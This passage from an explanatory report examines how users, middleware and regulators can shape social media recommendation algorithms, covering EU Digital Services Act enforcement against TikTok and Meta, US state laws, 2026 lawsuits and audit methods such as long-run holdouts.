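future recommendations. Shirali calls this the burden of alignment. Someone who looks less far ahead does better, by their own reckoning, to open whatever appears, and the system then goes on recommending tempting items.

A button can reduce the burden if pressing it takes the user a little effort and the system registers the press. In this example with invented values, the rewarding item is worth 10, the tempting one keeps people twice as long, and the effort of pressing the button subtracts 1.

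| Value of the tempting item | Recommendations to look ahead, without button | With button |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 6.5 |

The button helps because the user can object to an item without having to avoid it every time. Pressing it takes a little effort, so the objection is informative, since someone who was happy with the recommendations wouldn't bother. But in the model, the system learns from the signal as well as it can. If YouTube's "not interested" button prevents only 11% of unwanted recommendations, real users have to work much harder than users in the model.

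The model also assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that nobody changes what they produce in response. It does explain why steering by willpower alone is hardest when the tempting item is nearly as good as the rewarding one. In that case, the user gives up a lot now for a small improvement later.

### Protests that raise engagement

Because recommenders learn about one person from others, users can also act together. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 people, 32 of whom said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. On TikTok, readers have organised campaigns to promote books by authors from marginalised groups, whose work they believe the algorithm suppresses.

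The researchers model a system with a large group of users who like popular items and a small group who like niche ones. The system has incomplete data on users' tastes, so it keeps the strongest patterns and discards the rest. This can discard the small group's taste, in which case the system recommends popular items to everyone. If enough members of the large group interact with a niche item, the small group's pattern becomes strong enough to keep, and that group gets better recommendations. If the large group interacts with it too much, the system wrongly infers that its members like niche items and starts recommending those to them too.

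To test this on realistic data, the team trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books from readers' records on Goodreads, a book-review site. They then altered the records to simulate a campaign for ten lesser-known books, joined by four-fifths of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular ones. Recommendations for readers with niche tastes improved significantly, and the system's overall accuracy hardly fell. But few real campaigns could recruit such a large share of mainstream readers.

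Such a campaign can also benefit the company it opposes. Participants add likes, views and comments they would not otherwise have given, and a platform that profits from engagement gains from all of them, even if the protest is about its ranking. A successful campaign therefore gives the platform little financial reason to change the ranking. Ignoring content withholds engagement, but it doesn't make a neglected author more visible.

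### Users who set the weights

Value-based ranking lets people state what they want instead of signaling it through clicks. One argument for it is that people's needs differ, so no single ranking can suit everyone. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* cites research in which some users wanted to avoid unreliable posts altogether, while others wanted to see what misinformation their relatives were reading so they could talk to them about it. Members of minority groups have also reported that platforms mistook their posts about racism for hate speech.

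The paper describes two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants. In one, the researchers took people's priorities from a questionnaire. In the other, people adjusted the values themselves and watched their feed change. Participants then saw two unlabelled versions of their own Twitter feed and tried to pick the one ranked by their values. They could tell the two apart, but less easily when they had combined several values, though the decline levelled off as they added more.

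Across 188 feeds, the average rank correlation between the new order and the original was 0.06, so about 53% of pairs of posts stayed in the same order, compared with 50% for a random shuffle. The experiments show that people can recognise the result of their choices, but not that they would keep using such a feed or benefit from it.

Letting people choose may also harm some of them. In a 2022 review, Stray and colleagues ask what should happen when someone requests dieting videos and the platform can infer that they have an eating disorder. Refusing the request may protect the person's health but would override their choice.

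Bluesky already lets people subscribe to feeds that others have made, so a user might follow one for local news and another for astronomy. The app gets a list of posts from the feed maker's server and displays them. Tools such as SkyFeed and Graze help people build their own feeds. This openness also let Brady's team run its own rankings on Bluesky without asking a company to change its system.

### Middleware

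*Middleware* would extend this choice to the large platforms. A user would keep their Facebook or X account but have another firm's software rank or filter what they see. A newspaper, a church or a consumer group could each offer a ranking. A resident of the town might choose one that shows a random sample of local posts.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford University made the best-known case for middleware in a 2020 report. They were mainly concerned about the power of a few companies to decide what hundreds of millions of people read about politics. Even if the present owners behave well, later ones may not. Breaking up the companies might not help for long, because people join the network their friends are on and a new giant could emerge. Government control of what people see would endanger free speech. Middleware would leave the large networks intact but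 divide the power to rank among many competing providers.

In a 2021 reply, the legal scholar Daphne Keller supported the idea but listed problems that its advocates had not solved. Privacy is the hardest of these. To rank someone's feed, a provider has to read it, including posts that friends shared only with people they trust and never agreed to show the provider. Facebook allowed something similar in the 2010s, when about 270,000 people installed a personality quiz and its maker obtained data on up to 87 million people. That data then reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Limiting providers to public posts would avoid this problem, but they couldn't rank the non-public posts that make up much of what people see on Facebook.

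Middleware also costs money. If scoring a post cost a hundredth of a cent, scoring Twitter's 500 million daily posts would cost $50,000 a day, and every competing provider would have to pay for the same work. A small provider could score only the posts its users might see, but it would still need people to handle different languages, disputes and mistakes. Providers could charge a subscription, which most people probably wouldn't pay, or sell advertising, which would give them the same reason as the platforms to maximise engagement.

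The ranking challenge's extension was in effect middleware, so it gives some evidence of whether such tools are feasible and whether people want them. Its server returned a new order within half a second more than 95% of the time, but users of most platforms waited a second or two in total because the posts had to be fetched first. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week. Survey companies had recruited these people for a study, so the figures don't show how many people would seek out such a tool and keep it because they liked it. Middleware that most people don't install can also do little about what a whole society sees.

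Users who do choose a provider may choose one that agrees with them. On YouTube, people's own choices were more partisan than the recommendations. A partisan provider could also give users a worse picture of the other party than any engagement ranking does, by selecting the most foolish things that party's members have actually said.

Fukuyama's group could reply that its aim is to disperse power, not to make people moderate. Adults in a free country may read a partisan newspaper, and a market with many providers at least prevents one company from misleading everybody in the same way. This is a reasonable defence of middleware as a way to limit power, but a weaker argument that it would correct false impressions, unless providers also tell users how their selection differs from the full pool of posts.

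Platforms also retain power over outside tools. Block Party, an app that filtered harassment for Twitter users, suspended that service in 2023 after Twitter changed the price and terms of access to its data. A browser extension can work without such access, but only on computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones.

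## Law, liability and outside oversight

Platforms can usually block outside ranking tools, and they do not have to adopt a better objective when researchers find one. Laws and lawsuits can limit this freedom. In 2026, European regulators and American juries began to challenge the design of feeds, whereas earlier disputes had mostly been about individual posts.

### Why companies may not act alone

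Most large platforms make their money from advertising, so they earn more when people spend longer on the screen. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by 16 experts for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, adds that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in use. An engineer whose bonus depends on this quarter's viewing time has little reason to propose a change that would lower it, even if the chief executive would accept the loss.

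Competition adds to the pressure, because a company that makes its feed less gripping may lose users to a rival that doesn't. That risk depends on the change. The rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge hardly changed how long people spent on Facebook or X, so competition is a poor excuse for refusing changes like those. Switching off autoplay might affect time spent much more.

Some people stay on a platform that makes them worse off because leaving alone means missing what everyone else is talking about. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues studied this with more than 1,000 American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, first released in 2023. On average, TikTok users wanted $59 to give up their accounts for four weeks while other students kept theirs, and Instagram users wanted $47. But they would have paid $28 and $10, respectively, to have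 everyone leave, themselves included. The researchers estimate that 64% of TikTok's active users and 48% of Instagram's would be better off if the platform did not exist.

The study covered students and whole platforms, so it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from ranking. But it weakens the argument that people must benefit from a service because they keep using it. It also suggests that a rival with a better feed would struggle, since users don't want to be the first to switch.

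### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the most developed attempt to regulate these systems. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The table lists the articles that matter most for ranking.

| Article | Duty | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Explain in plain language the main criteria behind recommendations, and make any choice of ranking easy to reach | A missing or inadequate explanation or control |
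| 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, meaning predictions from personal data | No such version |
| 34 | Assess systemic risks every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on them | A careless or incomplete assessment |
| 35 | Reduce those risks by reasonable, proportionate and effective measures | Measures that fall short |
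| 40 | Give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks, and open public data to qualified researchers | Refusing access or making it impractical |

Article 27 also covers smaller platforms, though not the smallest companies. The other four apply only to the very large ones.

None of these duties depends on anyone having lied. A company can breach Article 34 with a feed full of accurate posts if it never looked into how the feed affects people. The Commission doesn't have to prove bad intent either, because it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for a negligent breach as well as an intentional one. Article 25 forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate people, as well as those that otherwise distort their choices.

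Article 34 also means that a company can't avoid blame by doing no research, because failing to investigate is itself a breach.

The DSA does not define "systemic risk". *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (Isola, 2026) lists the four categories that Article 34 gives instead: illegal content; fundamental rights; democratic processes and public security; and public health, which includes minors and users' mental well-being. The democratic processes category could cover a feed that gives voters a false idea of what other voters think. The TikTok case relies on the public health category, which is easier to connect to an injury.

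Researchers have had to wait for access to platforms' data. Approved researchers have been able to request internal data under detailed rules only since 29 October 2025. That month the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had made even public data too hard to obtain. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA, partly for obstructing access to public data.

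### The case against TikTok

The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024 and issued three sets of preliminary findings in 2026. These are formal accusations that the company can respond to before the Commission decides.

The first, on 6 February, concerned endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night, and its screen-time reminders were easy to dismiss. The Commission wanted TikTok to phase out endless scrolling, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender. TikTok called this picture "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

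In its July findings, the European Commission objected that minors could make their accounts visible to anyone and that TikTok recommended videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to strangers (*Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*, 2026). These objections have less to do with how a feed affects its reader.

On 6 November the European Commission issued a preliminary finding against the ranking of videos in TikTok's "For You" feed. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how interacting with one kind of video brings more of the same, which can be harmful when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports officials as saying that this was the first time they had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. They had deliberately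 examined videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. They argued that one such video is harmless but hundreds in a row can damage a vulnerable person.

The investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. They concluded that TikTok's own remedies don't work, because refreshing the feed helps only briefly and the effect of selecting "not interested" wears off. Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, reports that the Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose videos and to give more weight to what users say they want. In effect, this would replace one proxy, viewing time, with another, users' stated preferences.

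TikTok's own risk report had already acknowledged much of the problem. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the company uses "dispersion" models to break up runs of similar videos that are acceptable individually but may be harmful in large numbers. TikTok rated the wider category of risk as medium-high before such measures and medium afterwards. Its evidence for the lower rating included the number of rule-breaking videos it had removed. Dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so those figures can't show whether it works.

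TikTok calls the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate". Outsiders can't yet judge the dispute, because the Commission has not published its full evidence and keeps its testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. Tests can show fairly directly that a feed repeats a subject, but it is much harder to show that the repetition made people ill, and the ranking experiments published so far provide little evidence about teenagers.

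All three sets of findings remain preliminary. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, TikTok can examine the file and reply in writing while a board of national regulators gives its view. The Commission could then fine the company or accept binding commitments, as it did in December 2025 over TikTok's advertising records. HotNews.ro's *UE acuză TikTok că încalcă regulile europene cu efectul „vizuină de iepure”*, a Romanian report based on Reuters, says a fine could come in 2027 and mentions a separate inquiry into rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram. In July 2026 the Commission also issued preliminary findings on those two platforms' scrolling, autoplay, notifications and recommendations, according to Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*.

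The accusation about TikTok's ranking came more than two and a half years after the case opened. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, had already called enforcement slow in its February statement, *Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok under the DSA is a good step* (2026). X published several versions of its formula in a similar period, so a decision on one version may arrive after the company has replaced it.

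### The Dutch ruling on Meta

A court can act faster when it doesn't have to decide whether anyone suffered harm. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta over the feeds without profiling that Article 38 requires. Facebook and Instagram offered one, but users had trouble finding it, and the apps switched them back to the personalised feed when they moved to another section or reopened the app.

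On 2 October 2025, less than four weeks before a national election, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to give Dutch users a direct and simple choice and to save it. Meta faced a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million. The court held that repeatedly resetting a user's choice undermines the user's autonomy, which the DSA exists to protect. Meta said it would appeal and argued that enforcement belonged to the Commission and other regulators, not to individual courts.

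This remedy helps only people who use it. An EU official said that 0.2% of TikTok users choose the feed without profiling, according to Mediafax's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că își atrage utilizatorii în „găuri de iepure”*, which cites Politico. In the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, 24% had already chosen the chronological feed. X shows that option at the top of the screen, and its users may want to keep up with the accounts they follow, whereas TikTok's feed without profiling offers its users little. Easier controls would probably raise the 0.2%, but most people seem unlikely to switch.

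### Two European proposals

In autumn 2026 the Commission proposed two further laws. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that they are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The KIDS Act, proposed in September, would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement when they recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule. The word "solely" could greatly weaken the rule, since a platform might comply by adding one survey answer with a tiny weight.

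The Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November, covers consumers of all ages. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the act would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces from online platforms to every trader with an online interface. The Commission could investigate large cross-border breaches itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, a short time to redesign so many sites, according to the blog.

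The proposal would let users switch off addictive features. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* quotes several members of the European Parliament who object that the features would stay on by default, which one calls a "historic mistake". Their objection is strong if people change these settings as rarely as they change TikTok's feed setting. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) see significant advances but say parts need clarifying or improving. Both proposals still need the agreement of the Parliament and the member states.

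### American state laws and free speech

The United States has no federal equivalent of the DSA. Moehring and colleagues count more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 35 states in 2023 and 2024. More than a dozen became law, and companies or their allies challenged many of those in court.

A 2024 California law forbids platforms from giving an "addictive feed" to a user they know is a minor unless a parent consents. From 2027, platforms must also take steps to determine which users are minors. New York passed a similar law the same year, which takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the detailed rules. Both laws define an addictive feed roughly as one that selects posts using data about the user or their device. Posts from accounts the minor chose to follow are exempt.

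This definition is easy to apply because nobody has to prove that a feed is addictive. But it covers too much, since a feed that used a child's data to show fewer dieting videos would also need consent. *Better Feeds* criticises such laws for treating chronological order, which has biases of its own, as the only alternative.

Companies argue that these laws violate the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms could moderate posts, the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed according to its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. But the majority left open whether the same is true of an algorithm that responds only to how users behave, as a pure engagement ranker does. A company that shows readers whatever they will react to may therefore have a weaker free speech claim than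 one that promotes what it thinks is good.

In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand while the case continued, but blocked a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors. The judges reasoned that whether a feed is expressive depends on how its algorithm works, so the industry group NetChoice could not get the feed rules struck down for every platform at once.

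### Section 230 and claims about design

Section 230, a federal law from 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what other people post. If a user lies about a councillor, the councillor can sue the user but generally not the platform. Courts disagree about whether the law also protects a platform's decision to recommend a post. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), one appeals court held that it does, because arranging other people's material is part of publishing. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok showed her videos of a "blackout challenge". Another appeals court held that the law did not protect TikTok's recommendation because it was the company's own speech.

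The companies argue that ranking is their own expression when a state tries to regulate it, but that it is other people's speech when an injured user sues. These defences are in tension, though a court can accept both, since newspapers also express themselves by arranging other people's words. The *Anderson* judges instead relied on the first defence to reject the second.

Lawyers for young users have tried to avoid Section 230 by suing over product design rather than users' posts. In 2023 Carolyn Kuhl, the judge in charge of the California state cases, let negligence claims proceed because the features allegedly harmed users regardless of the content they saw. A month later Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases, ruled more narrowly. She allowed claims over features such as weak parental controls and appearance-altering filters, but held that Section 230 barred product-defect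 claims over algorithms that promote addictive engagement.

### Verdicts and settlements in 2026

Several of these cases produced results in 2026.

| Date | Case | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | New Mexico against Meta | $375 million | Jury verdict |
| 25 March | A young woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | $6 million | Jury verdict, which Meta has appealed |
| August | Nearly all US states against Meta | Up to $18 billion | Settlement without admission of wrongdoing |
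| November | School districts against YouTube | About $3 billion | Reported agreement in principle |

Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported the Los Angeles verdict, which came a day after the one in New Mexico. The Los Angeles jury found that the companies had harmed the woman's health by designing their services to be addictive. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and AP (2026) reported Meta's appeal in July. New Mexico's case is a less clear example of harm without deceit, because the state had also accused Meta of misleading the public about safety.

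Meta's settlement with the states ended a federal trial before a verdict. Anadolu Agency's *What will change for teens after Meta’s landmark settlement?* describes its terms. Users under 18 get a two-hour daily limit across Facebook and Instagram unless a parent allows more, and most of both apps closes to them between midnight and 6 am. They can choose a chronological feed, and parents who use Meta's supervision tools can make it the default. Meta may keep its personalised recommendations and the algorithms behind its main feeds, so a teenager could spend less time on a feed that still selects posts the same way. An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies and whether the new features work, according to *Meta To Mute Notifications During School Hours* (Leong, 2026).

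Meta will pay $5.3 billion of the total only if other major platforms adopt similar protections and meet related payment conditions. This gives the states a reason to bring TikTok and YouTube under the same rules, and it compensates Meta if its rivals can still compete for the user time Meta gives up.

About 9,800 claims are pending in state and federal courts, according to a Bloomberg count cited by Morris in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*. Morris also reports that Florida rejected the states' settlement as too small. YouTube's agreement needs the judge's approval and the consent of most of the school districts, according to NTV's *YouTube'dan öğrenci bağımlılığı davalarında 3 milyar dolarlık uzlaşma* (2026), a Turkish report based on Bloomberg's.

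A jury decides whether a product harmed one person, so the Los Angeles verdict doesn't establish what feeds do to teenagers on average. Settlements are even weaker evidence, because an innocent company may pay to avoid the risk of losing. But lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal research that the public would otherwise see only if an employee leaked it. In November, plaintiffs accused Meta of hiding evidence behind claims of legal privilege and asked the federal court to punish it. They alleged that Meta had improperly withheld or blacked out about 93% of the documents under renewed review, according to Takvim's *Çocuk "bağımlılığı" davalarında Meta'ya delil gizleme suçlaması* (2026), which relays Reuters.

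This kind of lawsuit works when the harm is depression or an eating disorder, for which a court can award damages. An adult who wrongly believes that their neighbours are angry has no medical bills and would find it hard to show any injury.

### China's rules on recommendation algorithms

China's national rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022, before the EU's did. Several resemble European or American ideas. Companies must explain the basic principles of their algorithms and let users switch off personalized recommendations. They must also let users select or delete the labels used to describe them. Companies may not design algorithms that lead people into addiction or excessive spending. The rules encourage companies to break up runs of similar items, as TikTok's dispersion models do.

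China requires services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to register their algorithms with its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The regulator has published lists of registered algorithms with short descriptions, but the public can learn much less from these than from X's published weights. The regulator presumably receives more than it publishes.

The same rules require companies to promote "mainstream values" and "positive energy", phrases that Chinese officials use for content in line with the Communist Party's views. Companies must display such content prominently on home pages and in trending lists, and have staff who can intervene by hand. A Chinese user may therefore be able to avoid personalisation without avoiding the state's influence over what everyone sees.

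If a platform demotes posts about a quarrel at a town council, residents might get a more accurate idea of how calm their town is, or they might miss a scandal. The council would prefer the quarrel to disappear in either case. When the government decides which impressions count as false, and nobody independent can compare the feed with the full pool of posts, residents can't tell whether the demotion corrected their view of the town or hid a scandal from them.

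### What outside checks can find

Before regulators can order a change, somebody has to find out what a system does. The available methods detect different things.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Whether a company did what a law or settlement requires | Harm that the requirements do not mention |
| Test accounts | What the ranking shows in response to particular behaviour | What real people come to feel or believe |
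| Long-run holdout | The combined effect of a year's changes on users | Harm that was there before the holdout began |
| Competition case | A platform that favours its own products | A ranking that treats all posts alike but rewards quarrels |

The DSA requires yearly independent audits, which the platforms pay for. An auditor could have confirmed that TikTok had a dispersion model without learning whether it worked. Judging that would require measuring how often users still get another video on the same theme. The Commission's officials say their own tests hardly needed the exact algorithm, which suggests that outsiders can learn much from what a system shows people, even if the company keeps its code secret.

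A *holdout* is a group of users whom a company exempts from changes so that it can compare them with everyone else. *Better Feeds* proposes requiring platforms to run holdouts for at least 12 months, publish the combined results and have an independent party audit them. Ordinary A/B tests last days or weeks and examine one change at a time, so they can miss small harms that accumulate.

In a hypothetical example, a company makes 20 changes in a year, and each worsens users' sleep by 0.01 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of one change, the company would need survey answers from about 157,000 people in each group. If the effects add up, the 20 changes together worsen sleep by 0.2 standard deviations. The company could detect that with about 400 people per group by comparing users who got all the changes with a holdout group that got none.

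A holdout compares this year's feed with last year's, so it won't reveal a harm that both share. Like shorter trials, it misses effects that spread through friends and producers. Someone also has to choose what to measure, because a company that records only viewing time won't detect other effects.

Holdouts can also expose people to avoidable harm. Martin describes a case that Bloomberg reported from an internal TikTok review. TikTok had kept about 10% of its users in a control group that didn't get changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One of them was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who killed himself in February 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. This doesn't show that the changes would have saved him. On a platform with a billion users, 10% is 100 million people, far more than a comparison like the one above needs. A law that required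 holdouts could limit their size, exempt safety features, and make companies end a trial once harm becomes clear.

For countries outside the United States, *Better Feeds* also proposes measuring harm to groups at particular risk and continually publishing a representative sample of the public posts people see in a typical session. Researchers could compare that sample with everything posted to estimate how much more likely a hostile post is to be shown than an ordinary one. Of the measures discussed here, this would be the most direct test of whether accurate posts together give a false picture.

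Competition law was designed for a different problem. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Recommendation Power*, distinguish independent advice from 15 other objectives that a platform might pursue, such as selling its own products, pleasing advertisers or increasing engagement. The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids the largest "gatekeeper" companies from ranking their own services above similar ones from rivals. It constrains recommendations in several other ways, but Franck and Peitz conclude that it doesn't regulate the power to recommend as such. They also explain that a platform's objective is hard to infer from its design, because the same ranking may serve several objectives. If competition law made switching easier, it might weaken the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe. But with more competitors, platforms could also compete harder for attention, unless people can judge which feed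 is better for them.

### Objections to regulating ranking

Critics say these laws punish companies for harms nobody has defined. Meta argued in the states' case that social media addiction is not a formally recognised psychiatric condition, and Isola, who favours regulation, accepts that "addictive design" lacks a precise meaning. Because of this vagueness, companies can assess different risks under the same article. Isola found that TikTok had added well-being to its list of risks, while Facebook and Instagram did not treat addictive design as a separate risk.

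Companies can follow the wording of an exact rule without serving its purpose. If endless scrolling were banned, for example, a company might just add a "more" button after every 200 posts. Precise rules are safer when they cover what companies must measure and publish, because they don't lock in the product's design.

The evidence that ranking causes harm is also weaker than people often claim in political debate. Most measured effects on attitudes and well-being are small or uncertain, and the best trials left out children. This is a good reason to be careful about bans and very large penalties, but not to oppose researcher access or long-run holdouts, which would help settle the question. The DSA requires companies to deal with foreseeable risks before anyone has proved harm, and governments treat many other products the same way. However, a risk shouldn't count just because someone can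 imagine it.

The most serious objection is that regulating ranking gives governments influence over speech. PPC Land reports that the US government has accused the EU of censorship and threatened tariffs. That complaint has some basis, although American companies have an interest in it. Article 34 lists negative effects on civic discourse and elections among the risks, and officials could use this broad wording to press platforms to demote lawful opinions they dislike.

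Rules about signals are safer in this respect than rules about subjects. An order to stop using viewing time as a signal applies equally to a dieting video and to an attack on the government. If a regulator orders a platform to show fewer sad videos, someone has to decide which videos are sad, and some bereaved people may find comfort in them. In the November findings against TikTok, the remedies mostly concern signals, but the evidence of harm concerns particular subjects.

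Even a rule about ranking signals affects who gets heard. If a law reduced the weight on replies, posts about the new library would rise in the town's feed and posts about the council quarrel would fall, along with those by the council's critics. A court could at least examine such a rule without asking whether the critics were right.
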